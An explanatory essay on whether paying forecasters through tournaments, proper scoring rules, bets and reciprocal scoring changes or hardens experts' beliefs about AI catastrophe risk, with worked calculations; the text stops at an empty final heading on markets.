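# Whether paid forecasting changes AI experts' beliefs about AI risk or hardens them

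## The dispute over AI risk and the ways of paying people to forecast it

Forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and personal bets all pay people for being right about the future. Many of their advocates hope that payment can also settle disputes, including the one over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe this century. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, tried this in 2022. Over four months, 169 people, some of them specialists and some skilled generalists, estimated the probabilities of several kinds of disaster. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes incentives both for accurate predictions and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, the plan was that combining the specialists'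 knowledge with the generalists' skill would make their forecasts converge. On AI, the two groups finished about as far apart as they had started. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

### Who disagrees, and about what

People in this debate are labeled by background and by opinion. The organizers chose domain experts for their work on a subject such as AI, regardless of their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. As for opinion, people in the concerned group give a high probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and people in the skeptical group give a very low one.

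Forecasters' backgrounds and their opinions on AI risk overlap, but not completely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a 2023 follow-up to the tournament. FRI recruited eleven skeptics, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%, and eleven concerned participants, whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. All the concerned participants were domain experts. Two of the skeptics were also domain experts, and the other nine were superforecasters.

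These numbers depend a good deal on how the disaster is defined. In the 2023 study, existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. A person can expect terrible things from AI and still think a catastrophe of that kind is very unlikely. Several skeptics objected to being thought unworried, and one wrote: "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

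Superforecasters can even give higher probabilities than experts for smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarizes a survey that the institute ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. For an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. Some of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore be disagreement about how fast it will progress.

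### Tournaments, markets and bets

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions and are scored on their answers, often for prizes. The Metaculus Cup is a small seasonal tournament on a public forecasting site. In its most recent round, the human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

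In a prediction market, such as the American exchange Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of 30 cents corresponds to roughly a 30% probability. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% can buy the contract without having to state that belief.

A personal bet needs only two people, a stake and an agreed event. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* offered another a small bet about why members of the public give far lower estimates of extinction when the question uses odds instead of percentages. The bet would go ahead only if somebody first ran a follow-up study.

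That condition is a problem because no one can score the forecasts on a question until it resolves, meaning that someone settles its outcome. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute expects the next batch to resolve in 2030, and the questions about 2100 will take much longer.

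The method is older than the worry about AI. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists in world affairs, and reported in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, that they were overconfident and had trouble beating simple statistical models. That study had no prizes and no public winners, and the experts would take part only after Tetlock promised them anonymity (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started an open competition among five research programs, with questions that ranged from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and each year it moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams,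 whose members were the original superforecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) drew on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Forecasting research turned to AI soon afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, on how quickly AI scores would rise on standard tests. The 2022 tournament applied the method to questions reaching to the end of the century, although the method's record was on questions up to about two years out.

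### What updating is

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence or argument. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

In an example based on numbers from Rosenberg and colleagues, a skeptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%. A warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. The skeptic will move to 3.37% if it appears and to 0.41% if it does not. These figures imply that the skeptic considers the sign about 67% likely in a world headed for catastrophe and about 20% likely otherwise. The ratio of these likelihoods is roughly 3.45, so seeing the sign would raise the skeptic's odds of catastrophe from 1:99 to 3.45:99, which is a probability of 3.37%.

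The average of the skeptic's two possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%), is 1%, the same as the skeptic's starting forecast. This holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. People may expect their forecasts to change, but if they expected them to rise or fall on average, they would already have reason to adjust them now. So forecasters shouldn't be faulted for keeping the same forecast over four months in which little evidence arrives.

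A concerned forecaster who starts at 25% and reads the same sign in the same way moves from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 3.45 to 3, or about 54%. Both people have responded to the evidence correctly and by the same factor, yet the gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 50. The concerned forecaster's odds are still 33 times the skeptic's, as they were before.

### From payment to belief

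For payment to change what someone believes about AI risk, several things have to happen in order:

payment → effort → reported forecast → belief → outcome → revised belief

Payment must first motivate forecasters to put in effort, and it sometimes does. One participant in the 2022 tournament, commenting under FRI's announcement, listed the reward for good performance "and for just keeping at it" among the reasons for not dropping out. Another engaged less than planned because the work took so long. The forecast must then reflect that effort, and it must be honest. Organizers try to ensure honesty with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

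Without some pressure to be accurate, people may state predictions that have very little to do with what they believe. In remarks on the website Edge, Tetlock describes how Dick Morris, a Fox News commentator, forecast a surge for the presidential candidate Mitt Romney. Morris later explained that he had known the campaign was falling apart and had wanted to cheer up his own side. Researchers call this expressive responding, which means giving an answer that shows loyalty but differs from what the speaker thinks. If Morris had been paid for accuracy, he might well have given a better number, but his private belief was already sound and would not have changed.

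The later links depend as much on events as on the forecaster. An outcome has to arrive while the forecaster can still learn from it, and it has to bear on the larger question. The forecaster then has to accept the lesson. Tetlock and colleagues describe two standard ways of rejecting it: arguing that the predicted event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Someone who predicts a catastrophe by 2100 can make the second argument until then, and the argument may be correct.

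### Revision, convergence and hardening

"Did payment change anyone's mind?" runs together three separate measurements:

- **Revision:** how many individuals changed their own probabilities, and by how much.
- **Convergence:** whether the gap between the opposing groups narrowed.
- **Movement of the aggregate:** whether the average forecast, or a market price, changed.

Two groups of equal size might put the risk at 1% (the skeptics) and 25% (the concerned), for an average of 13%. If the skeptics rose to 6% and the concerned fell to 20%, everyone would have revised their forecast and the gap would have shrunk by ten points, but the average would still be 13%. Everyone could also revise upward by five points, which would raise the average but leave the gap unchanged. A market price can jump because a rich newcomer starts buying, even if none of the existing traders have changed their minds.

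Scholars who try to settle disputes through joint research seem more likely to revise their views than to reach agreement. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 participants in 13 such projects and found that they rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came to understand more precisely where it held. One participant said that people do not change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Everyone in the sample came from a project that was published or came close to publication, so the results probably make the method look more effective than it is.

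Entrenchment, or hardening, is a further claim that needs its own evidence. One sign would be a widening gap between the two sides. As the Bayes example shows, the gap should widen in odds as well as in percentage points, and researchers should check how each side reads the evidence before they call the widening hardening. The other sign would be people discounting evidence because of the side it favors. An experimenter could test for this by giving people two studies of equal quality with opposite conclusions and checking whether they find more faults in the one that contradicts their view.

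An unchanged gap is neither of these signs, because it could result from people hardening their views, from a lack of informative evidence, or from both sides moving in parallel. Karger and colleagues lean toward a psychological explanation of the 2022 results. They suggest that participants searched for confirming evidence as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded, and note that strong proponents of AI risk were especially extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. That pattern is suggestive, but people who sincerely think the danger is decades away would also produce it, and it does not show that anyone's view was firmer in October than in June.

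### What payment might be expected to do

The optimistic view is that payment curbs wishful thinking. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people become more self-critical when they could soon be proved wrong, and that a side which keeps losing comes under growing pressure to reconsider. In this argument, reputation matters as much as cash. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes developed the idea in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). They argue that people who have to turn slogans into probabilities should become more moderate and should also see the other side as more moderate. According to Chen's *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (2023), the published study found such an effect on political attitudes.

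Chen's own experiment gives less support to one way this might work, which is by exposing forecasters to varied views. In it, 518 members of the public made forecasts and then saw the forecasts and reasons of supposed teammates, which were either similar or varied. Those who saw varied views revised their forecasts less often than those who saw similar ones, and were no more accurate. Everyone in the experiment took part in a tournament, so it cannot show how taking part compares with not taking part.

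A more modest view is that payment changes only what people say. Prizes would then stop people from exaggerating to support their side, and reported forecasts would move closer together while beliefs stayed the same. This would still be useful to anyone who reads the forecasts.

Others fear that contests harden beliefs. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign debaters to a side at random. The debaters came to believe the factual claims that suited their side, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove the effect. Prior conviction cannot explain the result, because the assignment was random. But forecasters in an ordinary tournament, unlike debaters, have no side to win for. The 2022 tournament fell in between, since it rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. One participant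 wondered afterwards whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" in both camps.

It is also possible that nothing went wrong, and that the parties differ for good reasons that payment cannot change. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesian agents must agree if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and on AI the priors plainly differ. The skeptics in the 2023 study tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a cleverer species, arrived on their continents. A prize for accurate forecasts about 2030 gives neither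 group much reason to adopt the other's starting point.

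## How payment rewards an honest forecast, and how little it pays on AI catastrophe

How much a forecaster gains from honesty depends on the scoring rule, the size of the probability and the date of payment. The gain can be large enough to matter on a typical question about next year. Under a scheme that pays $1,000 per unit of score, the gain on a question about human extinction from AI by 2100 is between four cents and two dollars, assuming someone is alive to collect it.

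### Two scores that reward honesty

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the first of the two common scoring rules in 1950. The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who says 30% loses 0.49 points if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

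Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p. The expected loss from reporting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster's report does not affect p(1 − p), so the expected loss is lowest when (r − p)² is zero, which happens only when the report equals the belief. Any other report raises the expected loss by the square of its distance from the belief.

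The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. If the forecaster believes p and reports r, the expected score is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when the report is below the belief and positive when it is above, so the minimum is again at r = p.

The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near zero. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, the Brier loss is one point, its maximum, while the log loss is infinite. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scores partly for this reason, since the probabilities in dispute may be below 1%. They also reject penalizing underestimates of risk more heavily than overestimates, as some scholars favor. Underestimating may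 well be the worse error, but they would rather give policymakers an unbiased forecast and let them account for the stakes afterwards.

Both proofs assume a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with a rule that pays 100 × (1 − (forecast − outcome)²), where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success, and reports 75%, gets 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a cautious enough analyst will prefer that. Such caution pulls forecasts toward 50%, so it would raise a 3% forecast.

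### What honesty is worth at 3%

In the 2022 tournament the median domain expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Imagine someone who privately believes 3% but reports 0.38%, perhaps to avoid looking foolish among superforecasters. The organizer pays a fixed fee minus $1,000 for each Brier point lost, or minus $1,000 for each nat. The extra expected loss from the false report is:

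Brier: (0.03 − 0.0038)² = 0.0262² = 0.000686 points

Log: 0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.9962) = 0.0620 − 0.0259 = 0.0361 nats

The organizer cannot settle the question before 2100, 74 years after 2026. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth 1 / 1.04⁷⁴ dollars in 2026, or about 5.5 cents.

| Cost of reporting 0.38% while believing 3% | Brier score | Log score |
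|---|---|---|
| At $1,000 per point or nat | $0.69 | $36.13 |
| Value in 2026 of that sum paid in 2100 | $0.04 | $1.98 |

Under the Brier score, the organizer would have to promise about $2.7 million per point to make honesty worth $100 today. The forecaster would also have to care about money that will probably go to their heirs.

Organizers want to reward research as well as honesty, but Liu and Saona point out that a scoring rule can make honesty the best policy and still pay too little for anyone to do laborious research. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects to lose p(1 − p), and research lowers that expected loss by the variance of the forecasts it might lead to. Suppose a month of reading would move the 3% forecaster to either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. The variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the month's work earns an expected 40 cents, payable in 2100. Reading that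 would move a forecast about next year from 50% to either 30% or 70%, again with equal probability, earns an expected 0.2² = 0.04 points, or $40, payable next year.

When a score pays this little, almost any other stake in the forecast will outweigh it. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, notes that proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only from forecasters who ignore the later effects of their reports. In his example, an expert forecasts on Sunday and again on Tuesday, and the public gets a clue on Monday. An honest forecast on Sunday might let the public work out the answer before the expert can profit from it, so the expert does better by hiding what they know. An AI researcher could easily care more about their equity, career or standing among colleagues than about $2.

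### Nobody collects after extinction

Even $2 is an overestimate, because it includes a payment for correctly forecasting extinction, which no one would be alive to collect. Under the log score, if humanity dies out, the honest 3% forecast beats 0.38% by ln(0.03 / 0.0038) = 2.07 nats, or $2,066, and a 3% chance of that is worth $62. If humanity survives, the honest forecast earns $27 less, and a 97% chance of that costs $26. The $36 advantage of honesty is the difference between $62 and $26. Without the extinction payment, the honest forecaster expects to earn $26 less than if they had said 0.38%, and they would earn even more by saying zero.

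Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, analyze a more general version of this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives w times as much weight to payments made if the event happens as to payments made if it does not. Under the Brier score, their best report is then

reported odds = w × believed odds

For extinction, both w and the best report are zero. For an event that could happen at any time, w is usually greater than one, because organizers tend to pay as soon as the event happens but wait for the deadline if it does not. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of some AI milestone within ten years, and expects it five years from now if it comes at all. At a 4% discount rate, w is 1.04⁵, or about 1.22, and the best report is 34%.

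Hoga and Lehmann looked for this distortion among 202 forecasters on Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after each question resolves. When these people said 25%, events with a fixed date, such as elections, happened 23.2% of the time, compared with only 17.1% for events that could happen early. The gap remained after adjustments for topic and for differences between forecasters. Impatience may not be the main cause, though. Half the forecasts covered no more than 118 days, and for impatience to produce a gap this large over such a short period, people would need discount rates far above ordinary interest rates. A tendency to expect too much change would also produce the gap. In reply to that kind of objection, Hoga and Lehmann note that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether an event would *not* happen, but people who expect too much change would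 make that error as well.

Nobody would learn much about extinction forecasts by waiting until 2100 either. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 0.9962, and one who said 3% will have given it 0.97. The likelihood ratio is 0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027, so an observer who began with even odds on which of them was right would end with odds of 1.027 to 1 in favor of the lower forecast. Reaching 20 to 1 would take more than 110 such survivals in a row.

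### A prize for first place

Most contests outside the laboratory reward the top-ranked entrants instead of paying everyone according to their score, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two people forecasting a single event, one who believes it is 80% likely and another who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the person at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If they report more than 90% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

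Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle, thought this way. He explained afterwards that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 3%, and whose rival forecasts 0.38%, has a 97% chance of winning, by their own estimate, if they forecast less than 0.38%. They have nothing to lose by doing so, since they could not spend the prize if extinction happened.

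*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a contestant with a large lead can gain by hedging rather than exaggerating. In the paper's model, one contestant knows the true probabilities, while the others know nothing and answer close to 50%. With at least 32 questions, if the informed contestant knows that the answers are 90% likely, reporting 70% gives a better chance of first place than reporting 90%, because it protects the lead against bad luck. Adding more questions does not solve the problem. But two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and neither can be sure what the other will report.

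Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery as a remedy. Every entrant starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organizer raises or lowers that chance according to how the entrant's score compares with the average of the others. An honest forecast then gives the entrant the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. If there are several independent questions, the organizer can hold a lottery on each and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, this method becomes almost certain to pick the most accurate forecaster.

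However, the lottery requires a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score, even though the log score gives a stronger incentive at tiny probabilities. The lottery also doesn't raise the stakes. With 169 entrants, as in the 2022 tournament, and a $10,000 prize for the extinction question alone, an honest forecast would be worth four cents to the 3% forecaster before any discounting.

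### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on AI catastrophe can reward the pessimist if the optimist pays at the start, because nobody could collect winnings after the world ended. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of AI doom fanciful, made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

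Let q be the probability of doom by 2030 and i the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Yudkowsky receives $100 in 2017 and, with probability 1 − q, pays $200 thirteen years later. He breaks even when

100 = (1 − q) × 200 / (1 + i)¹³

which gives q = 1 − (1 + i)¹³ / 2. At a real interest rate of 0%, the break-even probability is 50%. At 3%, 1.03¹³ is 1.469, so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.734, or about 27%. Yudkowsky gains on average if the probability of doom is above that level, and Caplan gains if it is below. Caplan should also allow for the chance that no one pays him in 2030. If he puts that at 10%, then at 3% interest he should accept only if he thinks doom less than 18% likely.

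At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the break-even probability falls to zero, because $100 would double in thirteen years without any bet. Caplan himself called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. In a comment under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" The deal is a loan, and a bank loan wouldn't be repaid after doomsday either, so a pessimist who can borrow at 3% above inflation should go to the bank first, however likely they think doom is. Someone who can borrow only at 8% should take Caplan's money even if they think doom is impossible. So an outsider can't infer Yudkowsky's probability of doom from his acceptance without knowing what rate he could have borrowed at elsewhere.

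Yudkowsky's motives weaken the inference further. He commented that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect public betting record, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive.

Caplan could also lose out without any disaster. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of AI transforming the economy should raise real interest rates whether people expect it to end well or badly. Rates in their data never went above 5%, but if a harmless boom pushed them higher, Caplan would have made a poor investment.

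In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Doubling the money in under four years means a real interest rate of at least 19%. At 3% interest, the probability of doom at which Colbourn breaks even is about 44% or higher. Few people with ordinary credit would borrow on those terms unless they thought doom quite likely, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's.

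Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is a fair challenge to someone who feels certain of doom. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% sees a 70% chance of having to repay the loan, and gains from it only by spending the money on something worthwhile before the end.

This kind of bet also doesn't reward anyone for changing their mind. Yudkowsky will owe the same $200 in 2030 whether or not he comes to agree with Caplan. A tournament that scores each new forecast at least gives people a reason to revise their forecasts.

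### The AI questions that payment can discipline

Payment has the most influence when questions resolve soon, there are many of them, and the disputed probabilities are well above zero. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that some AI model will pass a given test next year, but considers reporting 30%. She should expect to lose 0.04 Brier points by doing so. At $1,000 a point, discounted for one year, that is $38, about a thousand times what the same scheme offers for honesty about extinction. If 50% is the right probability for each of a series of independent questions like this, about 35 of them will typically produce evidence of 20 to 1 against a rival who keeps saying 30%.

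Some larger questions about AI also suit a bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet that five people made in August 2026 on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on such growth, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. Ignoring interest, the break-even probability is 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%, and whichever side wins should be able to collect. The odds still measure belief imperfectly, because money would matter less to the winners if the country had just become much richer. People who expect fast growth should therefore ask for somewhat better odds than their probability alone would justify. The bet will also resolve only once, so people can learn little from the result.

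Disasters that leave survivors are an intermediate case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2022 tournament results, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20% among domain experts and 9% among superforecasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so there would probably be people left to pay the forecasters. Someone who believes 20% but reports 9% expects to lose 0.0121 Brier points, or $12. That is worth 66 cents today because the money would not be paid until 2100.

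For extinction itself, organizers have to pay for something they can check sooner. They can reward people for predicting another skilled group's median forecast (reciprocal scoring) or for predicting early signs of danger. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that it is debatable how relevant the questions that resolve quickly are to the long-run risk.

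## Paying experts for predictions that cannot be checked

For questions that take decades to resolve, Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal relies mainly on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well someone predicts other people's forecasts (intersubjective accuracy). The hope is that if those people are careful and skilled, the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out the right answer.

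### Predicting the other team's median

The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them at random into two teams that have no contact. Members research the question and discuss it within their own team, and each then predicts the other team's median forecast. Once both teams have submitted, the organizer can pay everyone:

payment = A − B × (f − m)²

Here f is the member's forecast, m is the other team's median, and the organizer chooses A and B.

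Suppose A is $100, B is $1 per squared percentage point, and the question is how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. If the other team's median is 4%, a member who said 3% gets $99 and a member who said 10% gets $64. Both are paid within days, so neither the 74-year wait nor the chance that nobody survives to collect distorts the incentive.

The stakes are still low at small probabilities. Someone who expects a median of 3% but reports 0.38% loses $6.86 under this scheme. The organizer can raise B, or use a log score with the median in place of the outcome. With the log score at $1,000 per nat, the false report costs the same $36 as before, but the payment is due immediately.

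### When an honest guess is the best guess

Paying people to agree encourages them to settle on an answer that takes little effort. The 2022 proposal gives the example of three forecasters who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

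Forecasters can't rely on lazy answers if everyone knows that at least one of them, say Anna, will do the work whatever happens, and everyone believes that people who do the work reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too, since that is the only way to match Anna. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

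The proposal also has a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best report is

f = (α × her own estimate + π × the forecast she expects from others) / (α + π)

In the model, an expert's research gives her one unbiased estimate of the truth, and she knows nothing else about what the other experts will find. Her best guess of their forecast is therefore her own estimate, so she reports what she believes. If she expects the others to give a different forecast, she moves her report toward theirs. A skeptic who believes the risk is 1%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth will report (1 + 3 × 4) / 4, or 3.25%.

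### The 2021 test

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method in two studies. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online in early June 2021 forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the price of oil, new Covid cases in New York City and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers offered five $100 prizes in each of three groups:

| Group | People | How to win $100 | Median error (lower is better) |
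|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | 423 | Come closest to what happened | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Come closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Control | 433 | Random draw | −0.34 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

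This is a good result for the method, but the test was easy. The instructions told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, and that being accurate was therefore the best way to win. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the study used a separate expert panel instead of having two groups predict each other, so participants may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth. The control group's instructions also asked people to answer as they would among friends, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prize. The test was also easy because few people have a reputation or worldview at stake in questions about the temperature in Sydney.

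The second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their predictions were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies by their effect on 2020 deaths in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

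The forecasters' predictions of total deaths, which the researchers could check, were much too low. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and they put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring may not have caused the errors, since other projections from around that time were similar and no comparison team forecast under outcome scoring. But the errors did not affect the bonuses, so two teams that agreed on 280,000 would have received theirs in full.

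Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding answers that nobody can verify and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Many are so complicated that participants cannot tell how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive does nothing. But the review includes one encouraging result for questions about rare disasters. Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring people against a combination of others' estimates made their forecasts of low-probability events more accurate than no scoring did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did.

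### Shared mistakes and lonely dissenters

If both teams have the same bias, each will predict the other well and both will earn the full payment. The 2022 proposal concedes that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". It calls intersubjective accuracy a silver standard, to be trusted only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias or helps predict real outcomes. The plan was to pair every long-range question with a reciprocal one and, on questions that resolve within a few years, measure how quickly intersubjective accuracy diverges from accuracy about real outcomes. That would be useful, but it cannot show whether the relationship holds for 75 years.

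An expert who disagrees with the other team earns less even when she is right. If she has good reason to believe the probability is 1% and the other team's median is 4%, she earns $91 for reporting 1% and $100 for reporting 4%. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid if she just writes "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

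The designers' remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should take it into account. This works for facts that people accept once they see them, but it helps much less with arguments that all 50 people might read and reject, and much of the dispute over AI risk consists of such arguments.

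Forecasters may also base their predictions on the other team's reputation instead of the truth. In the proposal's example, a team that has to predict China hawks skips the research and copies a caricature of the hawks' views. To prevent this, the proposal would use superforecasters, who have a record to protect and no obvious leaning. It would also require visible contributions to team discussions, hold contests for the best written reasons, and keep team membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't collude.

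Even so, seven of the 19 Covid forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had not always reported exactly what they believed. They put the average difference at only 15%, which would move a 3% forecast by less than half a percentage point. Among the respondents, seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, four had expected the other group to be biased, and three thought they had information the others lacked.

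AI risk leaves more room for this because the panel's leaning is public. Anyone paid to match superforecasters or domain experts on extinction can look up that group's median forecast from the 2022 tournament. The organizer's choice of panel largely determines which side gets paid.

Reciprocal scoring could also make an unresolved dispute look settled. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk at 1%, a concerned expert puts it at 25%, and both correctly predict that a mixed panel's median will be 10%. They would report identical forecasts without either having changed their mind.

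### Paying for reasons that persuade

An organizer who wants beliefs to change can pay for arguments as well as forecasts. The simplest scheme would reward authors according to how far readers move after reading them, but that would reward a skilled demagogue as much as a good teacher. The 2022 proposal rewards movement toward accuracy:

reward = average over readers of (p − x)² − (p′ − x)²

where p is a reader's forecast before reading, p′ is the forecast afterwards, and x is the outcome, as in the Brier score.

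If an essay moves a reader from 10% to 30% and the event happens, the reader's error falls from 0.81 to 0.49 and the author earns 0.32 points. If the event doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and the author loses 0.08 points. An author who privately believes the probability is 20% expects to earn 0.2 × 0.32 − 0.8 × 0.08, which is zero. Moving the reader to exactly 20% would earn an expected 0.01 points, the most this author can expect, so exaggerating would lower the author's expected score. If the organizer paid for movement alone, pushing the reader to 30% would earn twice as much as stopping at 20%, and pushing them to 90% would earn eight times as much.

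For extinction by 2100, nobody knows x. An organizer could use a panel's later median instead, but if the readers are the panel, the safeguard disappears. Suppose all the readers move from p to p′. Their new median is p′, so the second term is zero and the reward is (p − p′)², which pays for movement in any direction. Paying for accurate persuasion therefore requires questions that resolve soon, or a panel that has not read the essay and whose judgment there is some independent reason to trust.

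### Markets that settle themselves

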